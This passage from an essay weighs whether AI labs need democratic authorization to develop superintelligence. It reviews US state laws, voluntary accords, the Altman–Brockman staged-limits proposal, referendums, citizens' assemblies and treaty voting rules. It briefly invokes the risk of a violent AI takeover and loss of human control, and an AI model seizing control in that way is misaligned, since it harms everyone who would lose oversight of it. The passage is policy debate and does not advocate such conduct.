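American states have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

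These laws require disclosure, which should improve what the public knows, but they don't decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developers write their own frameworks, and no official has to approve a model before its release. By choosing to regulate the industry, legislators did let it continue, in the sense that people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. But requiring a company to disclose a risk doesn't authorize it to endanger others, just as a law that makes a quarry owner publish his blasting schedule doesn't give him permission to drop rocks on the house next door.

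California came closer to setting a standard in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, a lab that met the standard could at least have said that elected representatives had decided what level of risk was unreasonable, though only on behalf of Californians.

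Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026, so it has the backing of a president elected by the whole country. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. Auditors may find dangers that a company has missed, but the companies hire them, and confirming that a company follows its rules doesn't give it permission to risk catastrophe. Like the attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI, the accord is mostly about how a company should run itself.

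Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Almost every government belongs to the UN, so such a framework could involve far more of the people whose consent is at issue, but so far it is only a proposal.

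The proposal that Altman and Brockman published on November 30 is the most interesting, because it has some of the structure that authorization needs. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Permission would come in stages, and a lab that couldn't show its safeguards were adequate would have to wait. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

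The scope is harder to define. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't measure the chance of catastrophe. The bigger problem is that the labs would be making the agreement among themselves. If a public body set the limits and judged the safeguards instead, much of the same design could work.

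Labs have also asked the public directly. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a chatbot. These exercises, like Meta's deliberative poll, were about how chatbots should behave. They did not address whether the technology was safe to build, which some of the public wanted to know.

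### Votes, assemblies and treaties

Häggström thinks labs would need voters' consent, through the elections he proposes, even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because success would upend every part of the labour market and change the whole of society. He also asks for a worldwide majority. The number of voters wouldn't make that impossible, since about 640 million people voted in India's 2024 general election.

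Ordinary elections are a poor way to find out whether the public accepts this risk, though. People choose a party for its tax policy, health policy and leader, and few American voters name AI among their main concerns. A government that won on the economy couldn't fairly claim that its voters had accepted a chance of extinction.

In a referendum, voters decide one question at a time. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, which had already been built at great expense. A majority of 50.5% voted no, and the plant has never run. The vote is an unusually clear example of a power to refuse, because the people who had paid for the plant had to accept the result.

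Citizens' assemblies are better at informing people. For its debate on abortion, Ireland brought together 99 citizens, chosen at random to reflect the population. They heard from experts and campaigners over five weekends and recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. That vote, rather than the assembly's recommendation, authorized the change.

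Even a very good sample of public opinion can't replace a vote on its own, because it shows what people think without giving anyone the authority to act. An exit poll may predict an election perfectly, but the winner takes office because of the votes. A jury of twelve can send someone to prison only because the law gives juries that power. If a legislature gave an assembly the power to decide on superintelligence and promised to follow its answer, the assembly's "yes" would carry the legislature's authority. An assembly that a lab paid for and could ignore would only provide evidence of public opinion.

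Saunders's first principle is that a lab should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, even if it can't hold a world vote. It should involve legislators, people from outside the United States and the public, and at the very least people who have no money or power at stake. It can stop involving more people when that would take too long or reveal too much to an enemy, but he would want real intelligence about such an enemy, not just the thought that one might exist. For labs that plead secrecy, he suggests asking about hypothetical situations before they arise.

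Saunders formed these principles while OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models. He recalls that the first draft left open whether the company would release a system rated "critical", the most dangerous grade. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such systems unless it could first reduce the risk. Saunders gives the company some credit for this. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers on whether a system was safe enough, and nobody outside the company had any clear part in the decision.

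### If the benefits are large enough, why ask?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, said in an online debate that he would rather weigh the harms and benefits of a development on this scale than rely on abstract ideas about what society has agreed to. He believes faster technological and economic progress would help people alive today more than the risk of a violent AI takeover would harm them, so he thinks pressing ahead is justified.

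Barnett's opponent asked whether he would change his mind if 100 randomly chosen English speakers spent several months studying the question and talking to experts, then strongly disagreed with him. Barnett doubted it, though he said this would depend on the details. He argued that people think differently about public policy than about their own lives, so the panel's verdict would reveal little about what its members want for themselves. He also said a few months isn't long enough to master the subject, and that when we design vaccine policy, we trust people with doctorates over people who have spent a few months reading.

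The first reason has some merit. A man might vote to slow AI down and then beg for a drug it invented when his daughter fell ill. But he might also vote for a speed limit and then break it on the way to the hospital, so it isn't obvious whether his vote or his later behavior shows what he really wants.

The comparison with vaccines is less helpful to Barnett than it looks. Experts estimate how well a vaccine works and how often it causes harm, but they don't settle how much risk other people should accept. Officials who answer to elected governments decide whether to license a vaccine, and in most cases people decide whether to take it.

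Barnett's position is at least consistent. He doesn't claim to have the public's permission, so his case depends only on whether his calculation is right. He also predicted that the 100 people would want AI development to continue at roughly its present pace, perhaps a little slower and with more regulation. If he is right, a lab that asked the public for permission would lose very little.

### Slow and mistaken voters

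Liebeskind has a different doubt about asking the public. She argues that democratic deliberation is slow and that people deliberate badly about problems they haven't yet seen. She imagines Thomas Newcomen, who built the first successful steam engine in 1712, calling a summit to decide how people should use it. Queen Anne, Louis XIV, Peter the Great and a representative sample of peasants attend, but none of them could have foreseen the industrial revolution.

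But Newcomen couldn't have foreseen the industrial revolution either. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, that is a good reason to give permission one step at a time, not to leave the decision to its inventor. Mistakes made by the summit of 1712 could also be corrected. Later generations noticed that children were working in the mills and passed laws against it.

If AI will cure diseases, people will die while labs wait for public authorization, but much of that delay is avoidable. Rees argued that governments should decide who may alter the climate artificially well before a crisis makes anyone want to, and Kent made the same point about colliders. A legislature could decide now what evidence it would require and how much risk it would allow, before any lab has a superintelligence to launch.

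Voters may also choose badly. Fear of a rival country might lead them to approve a gamble they should have refused, or they might turn down a safe system that would have saved millions of people. Authorization doesn't make a decision wise. A surgeon who thinks an operation is reckless should refuse to perform it even if the patient begs him to. Likewise, a lab with the public's permission would still need strong evidence that the benefits outweighed the risk, which is why Saunders lists authorization and evidence as separate requirements.

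### One country's vote

If Americans voted to take the risk, they would be voting to endanger everyone else. A treaty could include more people, but many of the governments that signed it would never have faced a free election, so their signatures would be weak evidence of what their citizens wanted. Countries that didn't sign would not have agreed to the risk at all.

States have partly solved this problem. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind the countries that voted against them. Those countries can't complain that nobody asked them, because they accepted the voting rule when they joined. Governments could likewise agree on how to decide about superintelligence, including the majority required and the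 highest risk it could approve, before they hold the vote.

One country's vote can still be enough to reject a risk. When Austrians voted against starting the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, they gave up some electricity and exposed nobody to radiation, so they didn't need to ask the Czechoslovaks across the border. A vote to start it would have put people in both countries at risk, though only Austrians could vote.
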